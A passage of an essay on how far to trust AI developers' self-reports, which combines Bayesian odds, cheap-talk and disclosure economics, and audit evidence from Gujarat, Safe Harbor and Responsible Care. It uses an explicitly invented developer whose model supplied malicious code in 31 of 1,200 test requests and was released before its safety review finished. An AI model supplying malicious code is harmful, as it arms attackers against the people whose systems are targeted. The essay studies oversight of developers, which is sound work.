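2. Between 3 and 14 March, our automated test system asked the model for malicious code 1,200 times, and the model supplied it 31 times.
3. We released Tarn-4 to business customers on 20 March, before our safety committee had finished the review that our framework requires.
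4. The committee has since completed its review and found that the early release put nobody at risk.
5. Tarn-4 can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help, and we take that danger very seriously.

The claim that Tarn-4 is the company's safest model was written to persuade and deserves almost no weight. Tarn would want to publish it whether or not it was true, and gives no measure for "safest".

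The test result looks like an operating record because it gives dates, a count and a method. Tarn's engineers probably used such numbers to decide whether their filters needed work, and if so, a wrong count would have caused them trouble. She can put a fair amount of trust in the claim that the system logged 31 failures. She should be less sure that the model supplies malicious code about 2.6% of the time, because Tarn chose the requests and the dates, and may have run other tests it didn't report.

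Admitting that it released the model before the review was complete could damage Tarn. If a law requires the company to follow its own framework, the admission gives the regulator the central fact of a case. Tarn has no obvious reason to invent this, so the reader can believe it with some confidence. She should still check whether newspapers had already reported that the review was unfinished on 20 March. If they had, Tarn was in Harris's position after the police had opened the suitcases, and it deserves little credit for the admission.

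The committee's finding that nobody was at risk seems more credible because it comes right after that candid admission, but its placement should give it no extra weight. As with McDermott's statement, the people who made the finding worked for the company and were explaining an event that had already gone wrong, and their employer had no reason to reprimand them for being too reassuring. The reader would want to see the committee's minutes and know whether it wrote anything down before the release. Rule 803(7) allows a court to treat a gap in a regularly kept record as evidence that something did not happen. If the committee normally keeps minutes and has none for Tarn-4, their absence would be more informative than the finding.

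Tarn might instead have given the release date on page 4 and the date of the completed review on page 90, without connecting them. Neither date alone would look like an admission, but together they would prove the same breach. If nobody at Tarn had noticed this, the usual argument for trusting statements against interest would not apply, because it assumes that the speaker knew the statement could be damaging and made it anyway. The dates would still be good evidence because nobody had shaped them to make an impression.

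The claim about software flaws sounds like an admission too, since Tarn is calling its own product dangerous. Whether it belongs with the admissions depends on what Tarn loses by making it.

### When an admission is good for business

In most industries, a warning about one's own product hurts sales, as it would if a carmaker announced that its brakes fail at high speed. But security firms would pay for the skill that makes Tarn-4 dangerous, and investors might take it as a sign that Tarn is ahead. The company could therefore have a reason to publish the claim even if it were exaggerated. If so, the claim would not be against the company's interest, and the reasoning behind Rule 804(b)(3) would not apply.

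A reader can give more weight to an admission that a competitor would not want to make about its own model. Tarn's rivals would probably love to claim that their models could break into well-defended software, but none of them would want to announce that they had released a model before finishing a required review. Admissions about failures of control, such as a missed safeguard or a test that the company never ran, usually meet this standard, while admissions about raw capability often don't. For example, OpenAI's acknowledgement that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy had no promotional value, and it weakened the company's position in the dispute over its framework.

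A capability claim can still cost a company money. If Tarn's framework forbade the release of any model with this skill, the claim would cost the company months of sales and be much more believable. Even then, publicity might offset some of the loss, since a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. It would be safer to judge the claim by what Tarn gave up than by how alarming its language was.

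A company can also admit a small fault to make the rest of its report more credible. Tarn might open its card by apologising for a mislabelled chart in the previous one. The apology is probably true and does Tarn no harm, but it might make a reader less critical by the time she reaches the committee's finding. She can guard against this by judging each remark separately. The apology is evidence that the chart was mislabelled, but it has no bearing on the early release.

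A company's record of admissions can make its other statements more credible, since people who own up to their mistakes tend to be more honest in general. If a company has made damaging admissions over several years and outsiders have later confirmed them, that record is separate evidence of its honesty. One apology, in a document that the company wrote and timed itself, is much weaker evidence. In *Williamson*, the U.S. Supreme Court was considering a single confession from a man who had already changed his story once.

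Operating records have a weakness similar to the one Clark described. When staff know that a test result will appear in a system card or go to a regulator, they are no longer recording it only for their own work. Safety testing can be part of an AI developer's ordinary operations, because the results may determine whether a model ships or which filter engineers repair next. The company can also do it mainly to have a number to publish. A reader may be able to tell the difference by asking whether anyone inside acted on the result and who would have complained about an error in either direction. Under the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic to declare that a system lacks dangerous capabilities, a result that understated those capabilities might have attracted much less scrutiny than one that overstated them.

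The sorting could also be unfair to a candid developer. If readers believe the bad news and discount the good, a company that publishes ten failures will look worse than one that publishes none. Readers can avoid some of this by keeping belief separate from blame. They can accept that Tarn-4 supplied malicious code 31 times without concluding that it is more dangerous than a rival model whose developer gave no figure, because the rival's failure rate is unknown. A report made up entirely of reassuring sentences also gives readers very little to put in the other two groups.

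These rules guard against dishonesty much better than against honest mistakes. If Tarn's test system misclassified harmless scripts as malicious code, the count of 31 would be false even though it is a routine record and an unwelcome result for the company.

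## How far should a self-report change an outsider's mind?

Sorting a system card into admissions, operating records and persuasion shows a reader which sentences deserve more weight, but it doesn't show her how much. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, does. It is easiest to use with odds. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that a company kept a rule puts the odds at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. When the company publishes a report, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the company kept the rule than if it broke it:

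odds after the report = odds before it × (probability of the report if the company complied ÷ probability of the report if it did not)

If the company would have published the same words either way, the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and her odds stay at 1.5. The words give her no reason to change her mind, even though they may well be true.

### A worked example

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, releases another model, and a reader wants to know whether Tarn finished the required safety review first. Before hearing from Tarn, she puts the chance that it did at 0.6. She then estimates how a company would behave if it had finished the review and how it would behave if it hadn't. All the numbers are invented.

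| What Tarn does | Probability if it complied | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that it complied | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.64 |
| Stays silent | 0.048 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Admits a breach | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

If the company claims it finished the review, she multiplies her starting odds of 1.5 to 1 by 1.19 and gets 1.78 to 1, a probability of 0.64. Her belief rises by only four points, because four out of five companies that had skipped the review would have made the same claim. An admission lowers it by 54 points for the same reason the law gives weight to statements against interest: a company that had finished its review would almost never say by mistake that it had skipped it.

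On her figures, there is an 89% chance that Tarn claims compliance, a 9% chance that it stays silent and a 2% chance that it admits a breach. A claim of compliance would raise her belief slightly, while silence or an admission would lower it a lot. These changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities, so her expected belief is still 0.6. A reader whose confidence would rise whatever Tarn published is making a mistake.

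She would also be wrong to count the same claim several times. Tarn might put it in the system card, repeat it in a blog post and give it to a journalist. If she applied the ratio of 1.19 each time, she would reach 0.72. But a company that made the claim falsely once would almost certainly repeat it, so the second and third versions have a ratio close to 1.

Now suppose that outsiders sometimes inspect companies' review records, and that this cuts the probability of a false claim from 0.80 to 0.20. The likelihood ratio rises to 4.75, and Tarn's claim raises her probability that it followed the rule to 0.88. She hasn't seen the records, and Tarn's wording hasn't changed, but the claim is stronger evidence because far fewer companies that broke the rule would now make it. Silence is stronger evidence too. If all the companies that stop making false claims go silent instead, Tarn's silence lowers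 her probability to 0.09.

The original 0.80 includes both companies that lie and companies that wrongly believe they complied. If honest mistakes account for 0.50 of that 0.80, ending all lying without correcting any mistakes would raise her belief after a claim to only 0.74.

Nobody knows these probabilities for any AI developer, though the accuracy of self-reporting in other industries offers some guidance. People can agree on the ratio even if they disagree about the starting point. With the original figures, a critic who began at 0.2 would move to 0.23 after Tarn's claim, and an admirer who began at 0.9 would move to 0.91. If either of them moved much further, they would need to explain why a company that had skipped its review would be so unlikely to claim it had done one.

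### When talk is cheap

How often a company would make a false claim depends largely on what it wants readers to believe and what it would lose by misleading them. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and the audience can't check it. Such a statement can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to give her the one that suits her. If Sally would be bored in the undemanding job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding job with low ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless of her ability, she will always claim high ability and the employer will learn nothing.

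Tarn is like the second Sally when it tells customers that it finished its review. It is more like the first Sally when it tells a government agency that hackers are trying to steal its model weights, because it wants the agency to respond to whatever threat exists.

The two sides' interests often overlap only in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker can then convey some information, but only roughly. Suppose Tarn knows the strength of its safeguards on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and wants customers to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. It doesn't want them to believe a much higher figure, because they might use the model for work its safeguards can't handle and then blame Tarn. An exact figure won't be credible, because if customers believe whatever number Tarn gives, it will add 10, and if they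 subtract 10, it will add 20.

However, two rough labels can work. Suppose Tarn calls its safeguards "basic" below 30 and "strong" above, and customers guess the middle of each range, 15 or 65. If the true strength is 20, Tarn would like customers to believe 30. The honest label, "basic", leads them to guess 15, which is closer to 30 than 65 is, so Tarn tells the truth. If the true strength is exactly 30, Tarn would like them to believe 40, which is equally far from both guesses, so the boundary falls there. If Tarn wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the boundary would fall to zero and "strong" would give customers no information. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

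In theory, an audience can always ignore cheap talk, and a speaker who expects this has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that people usually start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want to be believed. Someone reading a developer's self-report can do the same.

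Companies also have more than one audience. Farrell and Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second audience can make what a speaker tells the first either more informative or less. If Tarn wants investors to think its model is brilliant at hacking and regulators to think it is harmless, a single public document makes it harder to exaggerate in either direction. But Tarn might also tell a regulator frankly about a weakness in private and be vague about it in a document its customers will read.

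A developer that expects to publish many more reports risks its reputation if readers catch it in a false one. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, modelled the range between statements that anyone can fake without consequence and statements that nobody can fake. Within that range, speakers almost always inflate their claims, and audiences expect this and discount them. Unfortunately, a company that gave a plain, accurate account would look worse than it was, because readers would discount that too. In Kartik's model, the speakers with the best news also cluster at the top of the scale, so the highest claims are the hardest to tell apart. For example, many developers could call their latest model the safest they have built.

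The risk to its reputation deters a company from lying only if somebody is likely to discover the truth. That risk should therefore add more credibility to a claim that thousands of customers will test than to a claim about an internal meeting.

### Why silence can be bad news

Economists call a statement verifiable disclosure when readers can check it, as they can if Tarn publishes a certificate that an outside laboratory will confirm. A company can withhold such a statement but can't fake it. Grossman, in a 1981 article on warranties, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed why buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news when the seller could have made a statement of this kind.

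Suppose a laboratory has given five developers scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can publish a certificate showing its score or say nothing. If they all say nothing, a reader will guess the average, 3, for each of them. The developers with 4 and 5 do better than that by publishing, so they do. The reader now knows that the silent developers have 1, 2 or 3, and she lowers her guess to 2. This gives the developer with 3 a reason to publish. Her guess for the remaining two then falls to 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with 1 has nothing to gain, so a reader who finds a developer silent should assume it has the lowest score. Economists call this unravelling.

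Readers can treat a developer's silence as bad news only if they could check a published certificate, publishing it would cost little, and everyone agrees on what counts as a good score. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, found that when a product has several attributes and buyers want different things, even a high-quality firm may stay silent although disclosure is free. An AI model that refuses many risky requests might appeal to a school and annoy a security researcher.

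Readers must also know that the silent developer has a score. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. If he learns that his product is poor, he says nothing, and buyers can't distinguish him from a seller with no result. If each developer has a three-in-ten chance of having no certificate, whatever its quality, a reader should guess about 2.3 for a silent developer instead of 1. Developers with scores of 1 and 2 will then both stay silent, and readers will also guess 2.3 for a developer that deserved a 5 but never got its certificate.

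A developer can also decide what to find out. It may avoid running a test so that nobody can later demand the result. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé 2026) studies a sender who gathers evidence in private and wants the receiver to be as optimistic as possible. Suppose that Tarn, like the sender in Escudé's example, can display a badge whenever its private evidence makes its model at least 50% likely to be safe. If readers took the badge to mean 80%, Tarn could secretly choose weaker tests, earn the badge more often, and enjoy the same trust. The only reading it can't exploit is 50%, the lowest the badge allows. Readers should therefore assume that a company that passed a test only just passed, unless they know how it chose the test. In Escudé's example, the sender does better if there is also a tougher badge that proves at least 90%, because the receiver can safely believe more.

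### Do people read silence this way?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory. They had 324 people, most of them undergraduates, play a game for money at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer matched the players in anonymous pairs and drew a number from 1 to 5 for each pair. Only one player, the sender, saw the number and could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. In theory, senders should report every number from 2 upwards, and receivers should guess 1 whenever a sender says nothing.

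Senders came fairly close. According to the 2018 revision of the working paper, they reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s. But they reported only 44.5% of the 2s, and they reported 11% of the 1s.

The receivers were too trusting. In the two groups that got no feedback between rounds, receivers who saw no report guessed 2.24 and 2.28 on average, when the true averages were 1.73 and 1.80. Guessing 1 every time would have been too harsh, because senders were hiding many 2s as well. But receivers overestimated by about half a point, enough to make hiding a 2 more profitable than reporting it. When Jin and colleagues asked afterwards how often senders had reported their 2s, receivers underestimated the rate considerably, and so they also underestimated how often a missing report meant a 1.

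A third group saw the true number after every round. By the last 15 rounds, its receivers guessed 1.50 on average when they saw no report, close to the true average of 1.46, and its senders had become more willing to report their 2s. Weaker remedies made little difference. Receivers' errors were about the same size when the stakes were ten times higher. Jin and colleagues also showed some players how often senders had reported each number so far, but this did not significantly improve their guesses. Players who alternated between the two roles were shrewd about hiding their own low numbers but still naive when others hid theirs. In further sessions with 212 people at New York University, described in the article's online appendix, receivers overestimated hidden numbers by almost as much.

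Readers of AI developers' reports seldom get the kind of feedback that helped the third group. If a developer leaves a poor test result out of a system card, they may never learn what it was. Regulators and journalists, whom the experiment didn't test, may be better at judging what an omission means than students playing for about $27. But Jin and colleagues cite similar evidence from the film business, where studios withhold some of their weaker films from critics before release and audiences don't fully work out why.

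Every sender knew the number and could report it for free, so the design left out innocent reasons for silence, which matter a great deal for AI companies. The results are good evidence that people trust silence too much when they ought to be suspicious, but they don't show how suspicious to be when a company might have a legitimate secret.

### Matching the models to the claims

Of the four kinds of claim in a self-report, the claim that a rule exists best fits verifiable disclosure. A company can keep its safety framework private, but it can't convincingly pretend to have published one. Several large developers have published theirs, which shows that publishing is feasible, so readers can reasonably suspect that a developer without a public framework has no rule or a weak one. When a company only mentions an internal safety agreement, outsiders can't verify the claim because they can't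 read the text.

A company's claim that it followed its rule is also mostly cheap talk as long as outsiders can't see the records. The OpenAI spokesperson's remark about the "full" process resembles Tarn's claim in the table and should change an outsider's mind about as little. A legal penalty for false statements would move such a claim into Kartik's middle range, and letting an outsider inspect the records would move it closer to verifiable disclosure.

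How to treat a test result depends on how much of the test outsiders can repeat. Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's CVE-Bench score, but OpenAI chose which tests to run and report, and Escudé's cautious reading is a sensible default for tests chosen in private. Google said it had tested Deep Think but gave no scores. That rules out a lack of results as an innocent explanation for the omission, but Google may still have had a security reason. Some scorecards for AI developers would count the omission as a failure. This approach is simple and consistent, but it may punish a company for keeping a legitimate secret.

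A company can easily make a promise about the future, so the promise is informative only if the company is likely to want to keep it when the time comes or would suffer heavily for breaking it. OpenAI's pledge to halt development at the Critical level is most credible if a disaster at that level would badly hurt OpenAI itself, and least credible if the company thinks the danger is small and expects a rival to release a similar model the next week.

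### Innocent reasons for silence

Anthropic withholds some of its safety work for reasons of security and commercial sensitivity. Each reason can bring the likelihood ratio for silence closer to 1, though silence still provides some evidence. Suppose a security rule prevents half of all companies, compliant or not, from discussing their safety reviews. Tarn's silence would then lower the reader's belief from 0.6 to 0.58, instead of to 0.32 as in the original example.

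An outsider can ask whether a company with good news would have the same reason to stay silent. It usually would if the missing information is a description of a working jailbreak, because publishing that would help attackers even if the company's safeguards were otherwise excellent. Trade secrets can work the same way. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and she will earn more if the employer hires her before finding out. She refuses to tell whichever task it is, so the employer can't infer the answer from her refusal. A developer that never reveals how much computing power it used to train a model may be in Sally's position.

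Companies may also stay silent for legal reasons. Jin and colleagues describe research on drug companies that may prefer not to mention possible health risks for fear of lawsuits, and on firms that hold back good news because they would later have to explain why they had stopped reporting. An AI developer could have the same worry about publishing a flattering monthly test result. But fear of a lawsuit is a less innocent explanation for silence than security is, since a company with something to hide usually has more reason to fear being sued.

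A company's stated reason for withholding information is itself a self-report, and often one it could give whether or not it was true. A company with embarrassing results can cite security as easily as one with dangerous details to protect. Readers can still check whether the reason accounts for everything that is missing. For example, Tarn could keep the design of its filters secret and still publish the date its committee finished the review, because the date would not help an attacker. If Tarn publishes neither, security explains only why the design is missing.

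## How accurate has self-reporting been in other industries?

The table for Tarn used invented probabilities, but in some older industries researchers have checked companies' reports against chimney readings, public registers and websites. They found many false reports, though mostly in schemes that people already distrusted, and they found that the same people could become much more truthful after a change in who hired them and who checked their work.

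### How often were the reports false?

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly emissions report. An outside auditor takes the readings, but the plant chooses and pays the auditor, so the report is close to a self-report.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could strike off anyone who filed false readings. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites auditors and plants as saying that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, roughly $200. Plants under the usual system said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in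 the study, would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements, unannounced, at the same chimneys and drains. The auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found 59% of plants over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' figures. An auditor who wanted to avoid attention had good reason to choose a number in that range, since a narrow pass looks less suspicious than a very low reading. Some reports even showed much more pollution than the plants emitted, probably because writing down a routine pass was cheaper than taking a measurement.

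A more innocent explanation for part of the gap is that plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day. But this would not explain why so many readings were just under the limit, or why the gap shrank for plants that also knew their audit dates but whose auditors worked under different rules.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of the engineers' readings were within the limits, while auditors reported that about 85% were. If no auditor ever reported a compliant reading as a violation, auditors passed about 65% of the readings that broke the limit. The likelihood ratio of a pass was then only about 1.5, a little better than the 1.19 in the Tarn example, and a pass should have raised a regulator's confidence that a reading was within the limit from 56% to 66%.

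The history of Safe Harbor suggests that claims anyone can check from a desk are no more reliable than chimney readings unless somebody checks them. The European Commission and the US Department of Commerce agreed on this scheme in 2000 so that American companies could receive personal data from Europe. It relied on self-attestation, meaning each company certified its own compliance with seven privacy principles and no outsider verified it. The department then put the company on a public list.

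Galexia, a privacy consultancy, downloaded the Safe Harbor list in October 2008 and spent four weeks comparing it with the companies' websites. In *The US Safe Harbor*, Connolly (2008) reported that 1,109 of the 1,597 entries belonged to current members. He tested these members against some basic requirements, such as publishing a privacy policy and naming an independent body to settle disputes, and only 348 passed. Some of his tests were fairly strict. He failed companies that made customers ask for their privacy policy, and companies whose chosen arbitrators could charge hundreds of dollars an hour. By his figures, at most 606 companies, or 55% of current members, would have passed without those two tests.

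Connolly also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members. More than half of these claims had been false for over a year. Many of the organisations had once been members and may have forgotten to renew, so the claims need not have been lies, but they would still have misled customers who relied on them. Private seal programmes did not help much, since they were still vouching for 36 of the 206. Even the Department of Commerce overstated the scheme's membership, saying that month that nearly 1,700 organisations had certified.

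Connolly wanted the United States to pass a general privacy law, so he had a motive to find fault. However, he kept dated copies of the 206 false claims, and anyone with a browser could have repeated most of his work. He checked compliance with only one of the seven principles, so he could not tell how companies handled people's data, which may have been better or worse than their written policies suggested.

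The scheme also gave companies a reason not to put their privacy promises in writing. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could pursue a company for breaking a published privacy policy, but it was doubtful whether it could pursue one that had published nothing. Careful companies that published a policy may therefore have faced more legal risk than careless ones that didn't. In a submission to the European Parliament, Galexia (2013) noted some improvement in compliance and enforcement but considered the level of false claims still high.

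Factories' own pollution figures have a more mixed record. Since 1987, manufacturers have reported their toxic emissions each year to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for its Toxics Release Inventory. Plants reported large falls in air emissions, but the EPA's air monitors did not always detect them. This suggests that some of the reported figures were wrong, but monitors also pick up pollution from other sources and their readings depend on the wind, so they can't prove that a particular plant's figure was false.

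Another way to test such figures is to look at their digits. In many large collections of real measurements, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. This pattern is known as Benford's law, and the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). Guessed or invented figures tend not to fit it. Plants' reports of lead and nitric acid did not fit, although the inventory as a whole seems to fit reasonably well. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) used the law to follow lead reports over time and concluded that they had become more accurate.

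The digit test is better at detecting guesswork than systematic understatement, which is the main worry with self-interested reporting. If every plant reported exactly half of what it emitted, the figures would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the pattern.

Some of the errors in the inventory made companies look worse than they were. An evaluation published by NACWA, an association of American sewage utilities, found that factories were reporting acids they had used to neutralise waste as releases, when the EPA's instructions called for a zero. Others overstated their releases of impure chemicals. A company trying to look clean would not make these mistakes, so at least some of the inaccuracy came from people who misunderstood the form. Better instructions would have helped them more than a threat of punishment.

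### Did companies that made promises behave better?

A company can also report truthfully that it follows a code that requires very little. The American chemical industry adopted such a code in 1989. Its reputation had collapsed during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and its trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join.

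The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. It required companies to carry out certain activities but let them set their own targets. For example, it required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to verify the reports, and the association did not expel anyone for falling short in the programme's first decade.

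In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox examined whether members of the Responsible Care program polluted less than other chemical companies. They used Toxics Release Inventory data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

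In 1990, just after the programme began, member companies were dirtier on average than comparable non-members. They then improved more slowly, though King and Lenox were cautious about this result because the difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. They were more confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could probably point to real progress, but non-members had made at least as much.

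These results depend on figures that the plants themselves supplied. King and Lenox acknowledged that if members filled in their forms more carefully than other companies did, members would have looked dirtier than they were. This possibility weakens the comparison between members and non-members in 1990, but it matters less for changes over time, provided that each company's reporting habits stayed the same.

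Taken at face value, the study means that a company's membership of Responsible Care should have made an outsider think slightly worse of its emissions (a likelihood ratio below 1). King and Lenox suggest that dirtier companies had more to gain from joining, because they could learn more from the programme and could cite their membership as proof of good intentions after an accident. The signed self-assessments may still have been accurate. King and Lenox did not test them, and a company that had chosen an easy target could honestly report meeting it.

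By 2008, according to the business magazine strategy+business, two American regulators, the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency, were also offering amnesty, limited liability and confidentiality to companies that agreed to monitor themselves and report any violations they found. An admission that brings leniency harms a company less than one that brings a fine, so it is weaker as a statement against interest. But the offer may also bring out violations that nobody would otherwise have mentioned.

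Some companies did keep their promises to police themselves, but Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that companies with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. This gives little reason to hope that a public commitment will reform a careless company, but it means that a company's past conduct helps predict whether its new promise is serious.

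Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* reports that Short and Toffel found companies followed through more because regulators were watching them than because regulators threatened them. Short suggested that activists could provide some of the same scrutiny. She and Toffel did not think self-regulation could replace ordinary enforcement, but they concluded that it could be a useful addition, mainly for companies already inclined to behave well.

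### What made reports more truthful?

Most of these studies can show only that accurate reporting was correlated with certain conditions. The Gujarat trial provides better evidence about causes because Duflo and colleagues changed the conditions for only some plants. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed audit system, which ran through 2009 and 2010.

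In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew how likely a recheck was, but not when it would happen.

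In the second year, Duflo and colleagues also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The table compares the two systems across all pollutants near the end of the second year. The last two rows are approximate and are based on the earlier assumption that no auditor reported a clean reading as a violation.

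| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Violations that auditors reported as passes | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7 |

The reform eliminated about 80% of the false passes. A pass from a reformed audit should have raised a regulator's confidence from 62% to about 92%. Some false reporting continued. For suspended particles, 39% of the auditors' figures were still in the suspicious range just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' figures.

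In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. The result therefore wasn't due to better auditors joining the reformed system, and the firms had already known how to measure pollution. This is encouraging for anyone who designs reporting rules, but also a warning to readers who judge a report mainly by its author's reputation or expertise.

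Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that some would have failed alone. An auditor who feared a recheck but still needed plants to hire him would have had mixed incentives, and higher pay would have achieved little if nobody was checking. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give some evidence for the accuracy bonus and the rechecks. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked became more accurate, even at plants under the usual system, where nobody had told them to expect rechecks.

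Plants also polluted less when their audit reports became more accurate. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because they were discharging cleaner water. This difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

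The regulator did enforce those penalties, cutting off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. Yet the plants under the usual system faced the same penalties and still submitted false reports. Punishing bad results gives a company a reason to improve, but also a reason to hide them, and in Gujarat the incentive to hide them seems to have been stronger until somebody began checking the auditors.

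The nuclear power industry is a similar example, though the evidence is less rigorous. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Unlike the chemical association, the institute had a powerful government regulator behind it. It twice passed its findings on a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. No one ran a trial, so it is hard to separate the institute's influence from the regulator's.

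The chemical industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cites a federal report that said his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the industry's programme. He also argues that successful programmes usually face outside pressure and often use third parties to check compliance.

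Being easy to check did not by itself make a claim accurate. Safe Harbor membership was among the easiest claims in any of these studies to verify, yet hundreds of organisations got it wrong, apparently because nobody was checking. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when they expected someone to repeat their measurements and no longer depended on the plant for their fee. A reader who finds a precise, checkable number in a company's report should therefore ask whether anyone is likely to check it, and what would happen to the person who wrote it if it were wrong.

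### What carries over to AI developers?

These studies probably make self-reporting look worse than it is, because researchers tend to study schemes that people already suspect. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues beforehand that the audits were unreliable, and European reviews had criticised Safe Harbor in 2002 and 2004. The 65% from Gujarat is therefore a poor estimate of how often an AI developer that had broken a rule would claim to have kept it.

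The largest difference is that AI developers often have no agreed quantity to measure. Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney with the same kind of instrument can expect similar results, and they can compare those results with a legal limit. A second team could have repeated OpenAI's proxy tests, for example, to check for false scores. But even if the scores matched, the team would not have learned whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous, because repeating a test doesn't show whether it is a good one.

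Some claims in a system card are more like chimney readings. An outsider with the right access could check whether a company finished a safety review before a release date, how many times it ran a test, or what a model scores on a public benchmark. The lesson from Gujarat applies fairly directly to these claims, but much less to a judgment that a model is safe enough to release, because two honest experts could examine the same evidence and disagree.

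Safety frameworks also resemble Responsible Care in that the companies largely wrote them and chose their own thresholds. A developer could truthfully report that it had followed its framework even if the framework required little, so a reader would need to judge the framework before giving the company much credit for following it.

Pollution is also frequent enough to measure. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance because accidents are too rare to show much about any one company. The worst outcomes that AI developers say they are guarding against are rarer still, or have never happened. A developer with poor safeguards might therefore go years without a disaster, so a clean record would do little to confirm what a developer had said about its precautions.

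The honesty of leading AI developers is harder to study because there are so few of them. Duflo and colleagues could compare hundreds of plants and average out their individual peculiarities. Nobody can do that with four or five companies whose models, tests and rules all differ and keep changing. A researcher could instead count many individual claims from each company, but the claims would not be independent, since the same executives and lawyers might have approved all of them.

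A small industry may be easier to keep honest. King and Lenox thought the nuclear institute had been helped by having fewer companies to deal with and by regulation that reduced competition between them. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely. If one were caught in a serious false claim, the public might distrust them all, so each has a reason to care about the others' honesty. The chemical companies had the same reason after Bhopal, and it led them to create Responsible Care but not to check one another's reports.

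## Have AI developers' accounts matched what they did?

Researchers have scored AI developers on many commitments, but in little depth and using public evidence that the companies mostly wrote themselves. Critics have examined in much more detail a few cases in which a company appeared to break its own rule. Nobody has checked the developers' reports the way engineers in Gujarat checked the auditors' readings, by going back to hundreds of sites and measuring again.

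### Scores on the White House commitments

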